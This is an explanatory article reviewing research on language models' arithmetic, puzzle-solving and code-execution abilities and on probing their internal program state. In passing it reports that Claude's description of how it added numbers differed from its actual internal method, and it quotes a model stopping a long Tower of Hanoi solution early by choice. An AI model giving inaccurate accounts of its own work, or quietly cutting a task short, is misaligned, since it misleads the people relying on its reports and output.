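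A team that designs its own language or library can help a model by giving a new operation a new name. On the short programs, o3-mini was right 84–95% of the time with unfamiliar symbols and 41–63% of the time with familiar symbols whose meanings had changed. If the team has good reasons to reuse "+", a model that can run the code can detect its mistake, because the program will output −3 instead of the 15 the model predicted.

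## Arithmetic and symbolic puzzles: accuracy, frequency and length

The procedure for long addition is a short program. Starting from the right, it adds the two digits in each column, writes down the last digit of the result and carries a 1 to the next column if the result is 10 or more. These rules appear many times in language models' training data. They are the same for every number, so researchers can change how common or how long a number is without changing the rules, which is hard to do with ordinary code.

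### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of frequency in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They chose GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because its training data is public and they could count how often each number occurs in it. After two worked examples, GPT-J had to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. The researchers then calculated

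performance gap = (accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers) − (accuracy for the least frequent 10%)

GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication problems and 88.2% of the addition problems correctly. It was more accurate with numbers that are common in its training data than with rarer ones, by 77.6 points in multiplication and 16.8 points in addition. For example, it was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the training data.

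Someone who knows how to multiply wouldn't show gaps like these, but frequency may not explain all of them. The most common numbers probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. The gap nearly disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number. GPT-J was almost always right after eight examples, so frequency seems to have stopped mattering once the model had a rule to apply.

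Later models depend less on frequency. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on multiplying every pair of numbers from 1 to 99, and counted how often each product appeared in C4, a public collection of web text. The correlation between frequency and accuracy fell from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. Sato concludes that the models shift from memorization to calculation as they get larger.

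The shift is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because the largest model got 98.6% of the products right, leaving few errors for frequency to explain. If no two products were equally common, the highest possible correlation would be √(3e(1 − e)), where e is the share of wrong answers. This limit is 0.86 for the smallest model and about 0.21 for the largest, so the measured correlations are 31% and 18% of the maximum.

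Sato also searched for the smallest product that GPT-5.2 gets wrong when it may write only the answer. The model was right on all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. GPT-5.2 writes no reasoning by default, so these results probably reflect what it can do without intermediate steps. Because it made no errors below 127, its accuracy cannot differ between common and rare numbers in that range.

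### More digits

Length has had a more lasting effect than frequency. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Too little training didn't seem to be the reason. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, it was almost perfect on new products of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on written-out long multiplication, and when they continued training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

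The held-out products were new to GPT-3, so it had learned more than a list of answers, but what it had learned didn't extend to longer numbers. Some of what it had learned was shortcuts for predicting individual digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors (a number ending in 7 times one ending in 9 always ends in 3), and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would learn these relationships, and found that the models often got these digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

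The middle digits are harder because each one combines several smaller products. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* According to UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right after standard training because they had not learned to store intermediate results and retrieve them for later digits.

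Reasoning models can write those results down, and they do much better. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while the reasoning model o1 struggled only above nine digits. In June 2026, an update to sanand0's *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every answer right on seven products, with five attempts at each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but the digits of both numbers run in order, so the product may well be in the training data.

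For the same test, *Are LLMs any good at mental math* (2025) listed average scores of 96% for 12 × 12, 10% for two seven-digit numbers and 0% for the nine-digit pair. The 0% score doesn't show that the models failed, because the software had rounded the expected answer and would have marked a correct response wrong.

Random and much longer numbers make a better test. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 random addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. All the models that worked without tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's.

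One of these was misalignment, in which a model shifts one number sideways before adding. It might compute 5,555,550 + 123,456 instead of 555,555 + 123,456, and begin its answer with the digits of 5,679,006. The other was a wrong carry in a close case, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. Models write answers from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 11 + 19 correctly, a model must first compute whether the last column reaches 10. If it gets this wrong, it writes 2 instead of 3.

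About a fifth of all columns are close cases. For several models, the errors on these columns were roughly independent, so accuracy fell as in the *pⁿ* formula, where *n* is the number of close cases. A model that handles 99% of close cases correctly would get about 86% of 75-digit sums right if it made no other mistakes.

Bie and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. The model receives long numbers in groups of three digits, with a shorter group at the end if any digits are left over. The rules of addition are the same for 60 digits as for 61, so this difference in accuracy must come from how the model receives the numbers.

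### Inside a model that adds

Errors show where a calculation went wrong but not how the model was doing it, so researchers examine the network's internal activity. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, mostly with Llama models and with numbers small enough that the whole answer was one token.

They found *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, rather than a single procedure like long addition. Each heuristic belongs to one neuron, a small unit of the network that activates for certain inputs and makes certain outputs more probable. For example, they classify one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6, and it most raises the probability of the tokens "5", "005" and "05". Each rule is too crude to give an answer alone, but several rules usually support the right answer at once.

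Other researchers describe a more orderly division of the work. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) summarize earlier findings in *Close enough?*, according to which some components of a model estimate the size of the answer while others work out remainders, such as the last digit. Anthropic reported two parallel paths of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Here is how they could add 36 and 59:

| Path | What it works out | Result |
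|---|---|---|
| Rough size | 36 plus a bit under 60 | Somewhere near 92 |
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15 | Ends in 5 |
| Both together | The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 | 95 |

This method doesn't carry a 1, but when Anthropic asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method with the carry. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore not good evidence of how it computed the answer.

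The rough estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. If it were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is wrong by exactly 10. So if the two-path account is right, many errors should be multiples of 10. Sato found this pattern in multiplication: in the largest Qwen2.5 model, 90% of errors differed from the right answer by a multiple of 10 no greater than 100, compared with 58% in the smallest, and GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 was off by exactly 100. Sato takes such errors as a sign that the models do something like long multiplication and make a mistake in a carry. But a correct last digit combined with a slightly wrong estimate would produce the same errors, so we can't tell from them which method the models use.

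Models don't all seem to use the same method. Bolton and colleagues found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B multiplied, its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Similar-sized Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, though they got so few products right that they may have been guessing. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models found the first digit of an answer more easily than the last, which would be surprising if they had a reliable way to compute last digits.

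A set of heuristics can be hard to classify as either pattern matching or an algorithm. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, but a model with the two paths needs only the 100 possible pairs of last digits and a rough estimate of the sum, so it can add numbers it has never seen together. That is more than recall, and we would call it calculation if a person did it. The method doesn't scale, though, because the estimate has to be within 5 of the answer. That requires an accuracy of about 5% when the sum is near 100, but one part in two million when it is near 10 million. Long addition has no such limit, which is the main reason to regard what these models have learned as a procedure with a restricted range rather than the general algorithm.

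A neural network can learn an algorithm without that restriction. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with 321 parameters that trained on binary numbers of 2 to 6 digits and then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. It applies one small rule repeatedly and takes more steps for longer numbers, with 18 steps for 16 digits and 4,106 steps for 4,096 digits. Because this network only multiplies, it is weak evidence of what a language model will learn from ordinary text. A language model also has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can add steps only by writing them out before it answers.

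### School problems with changed numbers

In a word problem, the model has to decide what to calculate before it does the arithmetic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), at Apple, tested this step in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned each of 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, into a template with changeable names and numbers. They then made 50 versions of each question, keeping the numbers within a range that the models could handle, and tested 25 models.

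Scores varied among the 50 sets by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this a sign of fragile reasoning, since the steps are the same in every version. But random errors would also produce this variation. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 16 points.

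Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which is more telling because we would expect it if the originals were in their training data. This still isn't conclusive, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions, and if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would have scored higher on them. GPT-4o, the strongest of the models that didn't reason at length, did only negligibly worse on the new versions.

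Irrelevant details lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this reduced one model's accuracy by over 65%, and o1-preview's fell considerably too. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question without the detail mostly didn't help.

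A model that adapts a template in which every number has a use would probably subtract the small kiwis. Students also learn that school problems rarely contain useless numbers, and some might subtract the five as well, but the study didn't test any students. Still, the size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count, so a model that worked from the meaning of the question would include the small ones.

Newer models do very well on ordinary word problems. On Vals AI's *MGSM leaderboard* (2026), a multilingual test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.2% with reasoning and 94.8% without it in January 2026. The test's problems have no misleading details, so it doesn't show whether newer models still have this weakness. The nearest evidence on more recent models is the experiment that put Shakespeare's plays before programming problems. Accuracy fell by only one or two points, but the plays were obviously not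 part of the problems, so they were easier to ignore than misleading details would be.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, several of the same Apple researchers moved from word problems to puzzles, which they could make longer without adding new rules. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), became one of the most disputed studies of reasoning models. Its best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, a pile of disks on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least

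2ⁿ − 1 moves

so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, and every extra disk roughly doubles the work.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Around the same point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models lack reasoning skills that generalize.

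Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. The most damaging objection concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river under certain restrictions. The study had marked models wrong for not solving the puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat for three, when no solution exists. The objection is correct, and the revised study leaves those cases out. But the models had already begun to fail at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

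Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13, so Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger towers. The limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would explain incomplete lists, but not illegal moves. At eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves.

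*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of such a failure from Qwen3-4B, a small model working without extended reasoning. On a seven-disk tower, its first 22 moves were legal, but the 23rd illegally placed disk 5 on disk 3. The output then listed 40 more moves and ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was finished, although a solution takes at least 127 moves.

A small, constant error rate per move can't fully account for the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If its accuracy there was 95%, the same error rate per move would still give it 66% with eight. A first error after about 40 moves suggests a much higher error rate on the larger puzzle. Random token sampling wasn't the cause, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with eight disks when the researchers turned it off.

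The clearest sign of a problem is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the same peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the solution for ten. A program following the standard method would do equally well on both. The model's method apparently depended on the size of the whole task, perhaps because it took shortcuts when the task looked long.

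The same model could make only about four valid moves in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. Lawsen's explanation is that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't separate them because the rarer puzzle may also be the harder one.

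The study is therefore still evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in writing, even when they were given the procedure. It doesn't show that they solved puzzles without reasoning. People would also make mistakes listing 255 moves without a board, and the study has no human results for comparison. Current models are unlikely to fail at the same puzzle sizes.

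### Writing a program and running it

Lawsen's other experiment points to a practical remedy. Asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. They used the language Lua. In Python, such a program could look like this:

```python
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
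    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

move(15, "A", "B", "C")
```

To move n disks, the function moves all but the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top of it. For two disks it prints three moves: disk 1 from A to B, disk 2 from A to C, and disk 1 from B to C. For 15 disks it prints 32,767 moves. The model has to write five correct lines, and the computer keeps track of the disks.

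Shojaee and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether models reason, because the program is a standard textbook example that models have almost certainly seen. They are right that the models could be recalling it, though that doesn't matter to someone who only needs the list of moves. A fairer test would use a puzzle with new rules, for which no published program exists. The agents that wrote generators for Brainfuck came closer to such a test, since they had to build and debug their own tools.

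Models make far fewer arithmetic errors when they run code, but they still make some. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro use Python, it usually added the numbers with a short script, and its accuracy stayed much higher than without it. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Sato notes that a model may also skip the tool when the numbers look small enough to handle directly. An application that depends on exact figures should therefore always run the calculation as code and take the result straight from the program's output, so that the model can't miscopy it.

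A calculator also can't correct the wrong choice of calculation. If a model misreads the kiwi problem and writes `44 + 58 + 88 - 5`, Python will return 185.

### Machine-checked proofs

Bolton and colleagues point out that while models were still making mistakes in addition, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They mention several conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős and the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof in the language Lean was ready a day later.

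In Lean, a proof is a kind of program, and a checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The models can't have recalled these proofs, because nobody had proved the results before, and blind guessing would almost never produce a long argument in which every step is valid. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about symbolic reasoning, even if the models assembled them from familiar techniques, as mathematicians do.

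The proofs are much weaker evidence about how well a model calculates unaided. An accepted proof doesn't show how many attempts failed first, and the checker catches slips that would make a long sum wrong. As in the Bun port, mistakes that are reliably detected delay the work but do no other harm. Lean can also do the arithmetic in a proof, so the model doesn't need to add large numbers.

A language model that can prove a new theorem may still need to run Python to add up a long invoice. Bie and colleagues observe that people learn arithmetic first and build mathematics on it, but a language model's skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at arithmetic, because the two tasks require different things. A 100-digit sum requires no ideas, but the model must get 100 columns right and, without a tool, has nothing to check them with.

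## What models represent internally about a running program

A running program has a *state*, which includes the current value of every variable. A model that predicts an output by following the program should represent at least part of that state in its internal activity, while a model that relies on how the code looks need not. Researchers can look for such representations directly. According to an influential argument, however, training on text alone could never teach a model what a program means.

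### Learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function it computes from inputs to outputs.

They imagine training a language model on all the valid Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. Their argument has three steps:

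- Knowing what a Java program means includes knowing how to run it.
- The text of Java programs doesn't contain information about how to run them.
- A model can't learn something that its training data contains no information about.

The model therefore can't learn what Java programs mean, and more code of the same kind wouldn't help. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair to the model, but their point is that it is unfair only because of what the training data lacks.

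Bender and Koller also discuss an objection based on the *unit tests* in Java code on GitHub, which are short pieces of code that check other code. For example, `assertEquals(12, add(5, 7))` checks that the function `add` returns 12 for the inputs 5 and 7. They concede that a model could conceivably learn meaning from such pairs of inputs and expected outputs, but only if its developers have given it the ability to identify and interpret unit tests.

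This concession is large because real training data also includes tutorials that show what a program prints and comments that state results, so the second step is false for the data that companies use. Many models also learn from running code during post-training. The thought experiment therefore has little bearing on current models, and a current model that predicts outputs well doesn't refute it. Researchers can still test the condition about developers by checking whether a model needs special equipment to learn from inputs and outputs in its text, or whether next-token prediction is enough.

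### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested this with Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Their programs had no loops or conditions and used only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The grid was 8 × 8, with obstacles in some spaces.

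They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example listed the five starting grids and the five resulting grids as text, followed by the program. The text never showed where the robot was partway through a run. They then trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on these examples, using only next-token prediction.

In each test, the model received five new pairs of grids and had to write a program. The program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right results. For the first half of training, the model solved about 10% of the problems and often repeated the same program. It then began to write more varied programs, and its accuracy reached 25% three quarters of the way through training. In the last quarter, accuracy rose to 92.4%.

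That score is evidence against Bender and Koller's condition, because nobody built in an ability to interpret the examples. But the data was unusually convenient because every program came with five correct examples, always in the same place and format, which is true of very little code on GitHub.

To find out whether the model also represented the robot's state, Jin and Rinard used *probing*. As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to recover some fact from those numbers. The procedure had four steps:

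1. The model wrote a program, and the researchers saved its hidden state for each command, averaged over the layers to give 1,024 numbers.
2. They ran the program up to that command and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle.
3. They trained a probe to predict these three facts from the 1,024 numbers.
4. They tested the probe on programs that the model wrote for new grids.

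The probe learns during this procedure, but the model doesn't change. The simplest probe could only add up the numbers with different weights. The other two were small neural networks with one or two extra layers. Jin and Rinard combined the accuracy for the three facts into a single score:

combined accuracy = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

By the end of training, the three probes scored 63.2%, 79.1% and 82.3%. The saved numbers came from just before the model wrote each command, so each probe had to predict the effect of a command that wasn't yet in the text.

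In the second half of training, the probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose together, with a close fit (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers saved the model about every 5% of the way through training, which gives only about ten points, and two quantities that both improve with training will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

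They also trained probes to predict where the robot would be later. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%. Someone who knew the robot's current state perfectly and assumed that it wouldn't change would score 75.6%. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, lower than the 83.9% that person would score. The model may have been planning its next commands, but the probe's lead at two commands is only 1.7 percentage points.

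### Changing the meaning of the commands

A probe might also succeed if the hidden states contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. Because the probe is trained on the right answers, it could learn what the commands do and work out the robot's state from the list. In that case, its success would not show that the model had learned what the commands do.

Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the commands new meanings. They ran the same programs again under those meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting program states from the saved hidden states.

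| Command | Original meaning | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| putMarker | Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |
| turnRight | Turn right | Turn left | Move forward |
| turnLeft | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
| move | Move forward | Move forward | Turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turnRight, move". Under the original meanings, the robot ends one space east, facing east. Under the flipped meanings, it ends one space west, facing west, and under the adversarial meanings, it ends one space north, facing west.

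If the hidden states hold only a list of commands, the list should be equally useful for any set of meanings, and the new probes should do as well as the old ones. If the hidden states represent the robot's real position, the new probes should do worse, because they have to convert it into a different one. They did do worse:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
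| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings were easier to recover from the hidden states than either alternative, so training had somehow fitted the hidden states to them. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the hidden states favor no particular meaning and the probe works out the meanings itself.

It's harder to say how much of the robot's state the model was tracking. The adversarial meanings produced the larger drops, but they also make the task harder, because four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two originally, and a probe that reads a list of commands would have more turns to follow. In a related experiment, most of the gap between the original and adversarial meanings did come from the robot's direction.

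The flipped meanings are a fairer comparison, since they only mirror the original path, but there the drops were between 1.7 and 5.9 points. Even those drops may have a simpler cause, which is that the prompt included the resulting grids. These show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so they could help only a probe for those meanings. When Jin and Rinard replaced the resulting grids with empty ones and supplied the program themselves, the best probe recovered the state after the previous command 82.5% of the time under the original meanings and 82.4% under the flipped ones. The model had never seen such empty grids in training, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the resulting grids explain part of the difference.

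### Present but not necessarily used

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) illustrates this with an invented model that chooses between two answers, A and B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It therefore always answers A, but a probe could use B's score to identify the right answer every time, including when the model is wrong.

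To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with another toy language. Each program had 16 assignments and a question about one variable. In a shortened example, the lines `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j` are followed by the question `#w:`, and the answer is 2. Other assignments were distractors, and tracing the variable back to its value could take up to four steps. After training on 450,000 programs, a model with 38 million parameters answered over 99.9% of new questions correctly.

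The researchers ran the model on a program and on a copy with only the original number changed. They copied the hidden state for one token at one layer from the second run into the first, then let the model finish. If the model gave the new number, that hidden state must have carried the value that determined the answer. They repeated this at different tokens and layers, which let them trace the number from line to line until it reached the question.

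The model also kept an earlier shortcut. Partway through training, it reached 56% accuracy largely by answering with a number from the first or second line. The finished model still often took the answer directly from the first line when the answer appeared there, and followed the chain of assignments when it didn't. A shortcut and a general method can evidently exist in the same network, as the heuristics for arithmetic also suggest.

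Simple probes recovered only 31% of the variables' values and 9% of complete program states from this model, yet it answered almost perfectly. It did not keep a full list of variables in a form that such probes could read, perhaps because it needed only the variable in the question. Probing alone therefore cannot prove that a model lacks some information, or that it uses the information a probe finds.

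### From toy languages to full-size models

The two toy experiments show that next-token prediction can teach a network what commands do and how to pass values from one variable to another. They don't show that a large model has learned the same things about Python. Each toy model trained only on hundreds of thousands of programs in one tiny language without loops. A large model has more capacity and much more varied data, but it might find other ways to predict most code, so researchers have to examine large models directly.

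Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied 16 models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They used short Python programs with single-digit answers, which the models had to give without writing any steps. At each layer, they tested whether a probe could recover the right answer from the hidden state. They also tested whether the model's own remaining layers could produce that answer after the researchers moved the hidden state into a prompt without the program.

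In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. In some cases the answer never became usable, and in others it did but the model's final answer was still wrong. When the researchers reinserted the usable hidden state from these failed runs at a later layer, the model gave the right answer 47.8% of the time.

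That figure is less impressive than it looks, because those hidden states were chosen for producing the right answer in the other prompt. Finding them also requires knowing the right answer, so the method can't correct a model in practice.

A comparison between two ways of writing the same program is more convincing. One version used a loop and the other wrote out each repetition as a separate line:

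```python
x = 3
for i in range(2):
    x = x + 2
```

```python
x = 3
x = x + 2
x = x + 2
```

Both versions give 7. The model did worse on the version without a loop, even though there is less to work out. For a harder kind of program, in which two variables affected each other, the researchers copied part of the activity in two late layers from the version with a loop to the version without one. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while activity from a randomly chosen program corrected none. So a full-size code model uses this late activity to produce its answer, at least sometimes. But because the two versions have the same answer, the copied activity may have contained only the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model had kept track of the variables along the way.

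The evidence about variables is weaker. Ravulapalli and Chadha mostly studied whether models remember which words are paired in a list. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, pushing the hidden state toward their probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 mistakes, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. But on real Python programs, their probes for a variable's final value did barely better than guessing among the values already in the prompt.

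Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for something more general than a value, namely the job a variable does. One variable may count steps, another may add up a total, and a third may hold the best candidate so far, like `best` in this loop:

```python
for x in numbers:
    if x > best:
        best = x
```

They labeled 11 such roles in about 127,000 files of real code and trained probes on five general models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes could usually distinguish a variable with a given role from a similar one without it, and giving the variables neutral names made little difference.

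The researchers then edited the code so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81–88% of the time. A classifier given only the code's text did so 75% of the time, so much of the signal was available from the text alone. The probes still classified 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role they had lost.

Finally, Vasson and colleagues tried to control the code that three of the models wrote by adding the pattern for a role to their hidden states. This produced working changes no more reliably than adding random patterns did. In one case it turned an empty placeholder into a working search, but more often it changed the variables' roles and broke the program. The experiment gives no good evidence that the models use these patterns to write correct code, though they may use the information in a more complicated way than adding one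 pattern can imitate.

### Coding agents at work

Agents work on much larger programs and can see only part of the code at a time. For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They saved the models' hidden states during the runs, tested the code after every edit, and trained probes on these states to predict whether the current version passed its tests.

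The best probe had an AUC of 0.83, which means that 83% of the time it scores a random moment when the code passes higher than a random moment when the code fails. Probes trained on shuffled labels got 50%, the same as guessing. No task appeared in both training and testing, so the probes can't have memorized which of the test tasks the agents solved.

They could still have relied on clues other than the code. For example, the agent's context may already include a report that the tests passed, or the task may look easy from the start. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states mix information about the program with information about the task and the conversation.

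They also found that probes could predict test results better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, and they interpret this as a sign that the agents represent programs they haven't written yet. But the typical run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code was probably often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe that detected a promising run would also do well, even if the agent had no representation of future edits. Since Silva and colleagues didn't change the hidden states, the study doesn't show whether the agents used this information to decide what to do. Such a probe could still be useful for warning that an agent's code is likely to fail.

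### Training on records of program runs

Developers can train a model directly on what programs do when they run, rather than rely on it to infer this from ordinary code. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on *execution traces*, which record the variables' values before each line runs. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions, as well as solutions to contest problems and the tests of over 21,000 software projects. They added the traces after ordinary pre-training, in a middle phase of training that also included records of agents working on code.

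The following function is one of their examples with more descriptive names. It returns 6 when *start* is 1 and *times* is 3:

```python
def grow(start, times):
    total = start
    for step in range(times):
        total += total * step
    return total
```

A simplified trace looks like this. As in the real data, it leaves out values that haven't changed.

| Next line to run | New values |
|---|---|
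| `total = start` | start is 1, times is 3 |
| `for step in range(times)` | total is 1 |
| `total += total * step` | step is 0 |
| `for step in range(times)` | |
| `total += total * step` | step is 1 |
| `for step in range(times)` | total is 2 |
| `total += total * step` | step is 2 |
| `for step in range(times)` | total is 6 |
| `return total` | |

The model learns to write the whole table from the code and the starting point. To measure the effect, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Each row of the next table adds one kind of data to the mixture in the row above. The first two columns of scores come from CRUXEval, which also has a version where the model gets the output and must find an input that produces it.

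| Data added in the middle phase | Outputs | Inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Changes to GitHub projects | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Records of agents at work | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

The jump in output prediction isn't surprising, since traces teach almost exactly that skill. Input prediction, which requires reasoning from output back to input, rose by only 5.7 points, and the ability to fix bugs in real projects didn't improve at all. An agent fixing a bug can run the code, so it may gain little from being better at predicting what the code does. It also has to find the right file and decide what the program should do, which traces don't teach.

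The full-size model could answer the output questions in several ways. The team tested it before and after reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics.

| How the model answered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in the ordinary format | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Directly, in the trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| With a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| With reasoning in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

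Even after training on so many traces, the model was much less accurate when it had to give the output without writing a trace first. With a full trace, it could read earlier values in its own text instead of keeping them in its hidden states. On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the intermediate states it wrote were exactly right. Written states are also easier to check than states that only a probe can find, because a person can compare them with a real run.

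Ordinary language eventually worked better than traces, though it took an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for traces. The traces may have helped the model reason in ordinary language too, but they probably aren't necessary for that. Meta's team also tested whether models could tell if 230 small Python programs would ever stop running. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, were both right 94% of the time.
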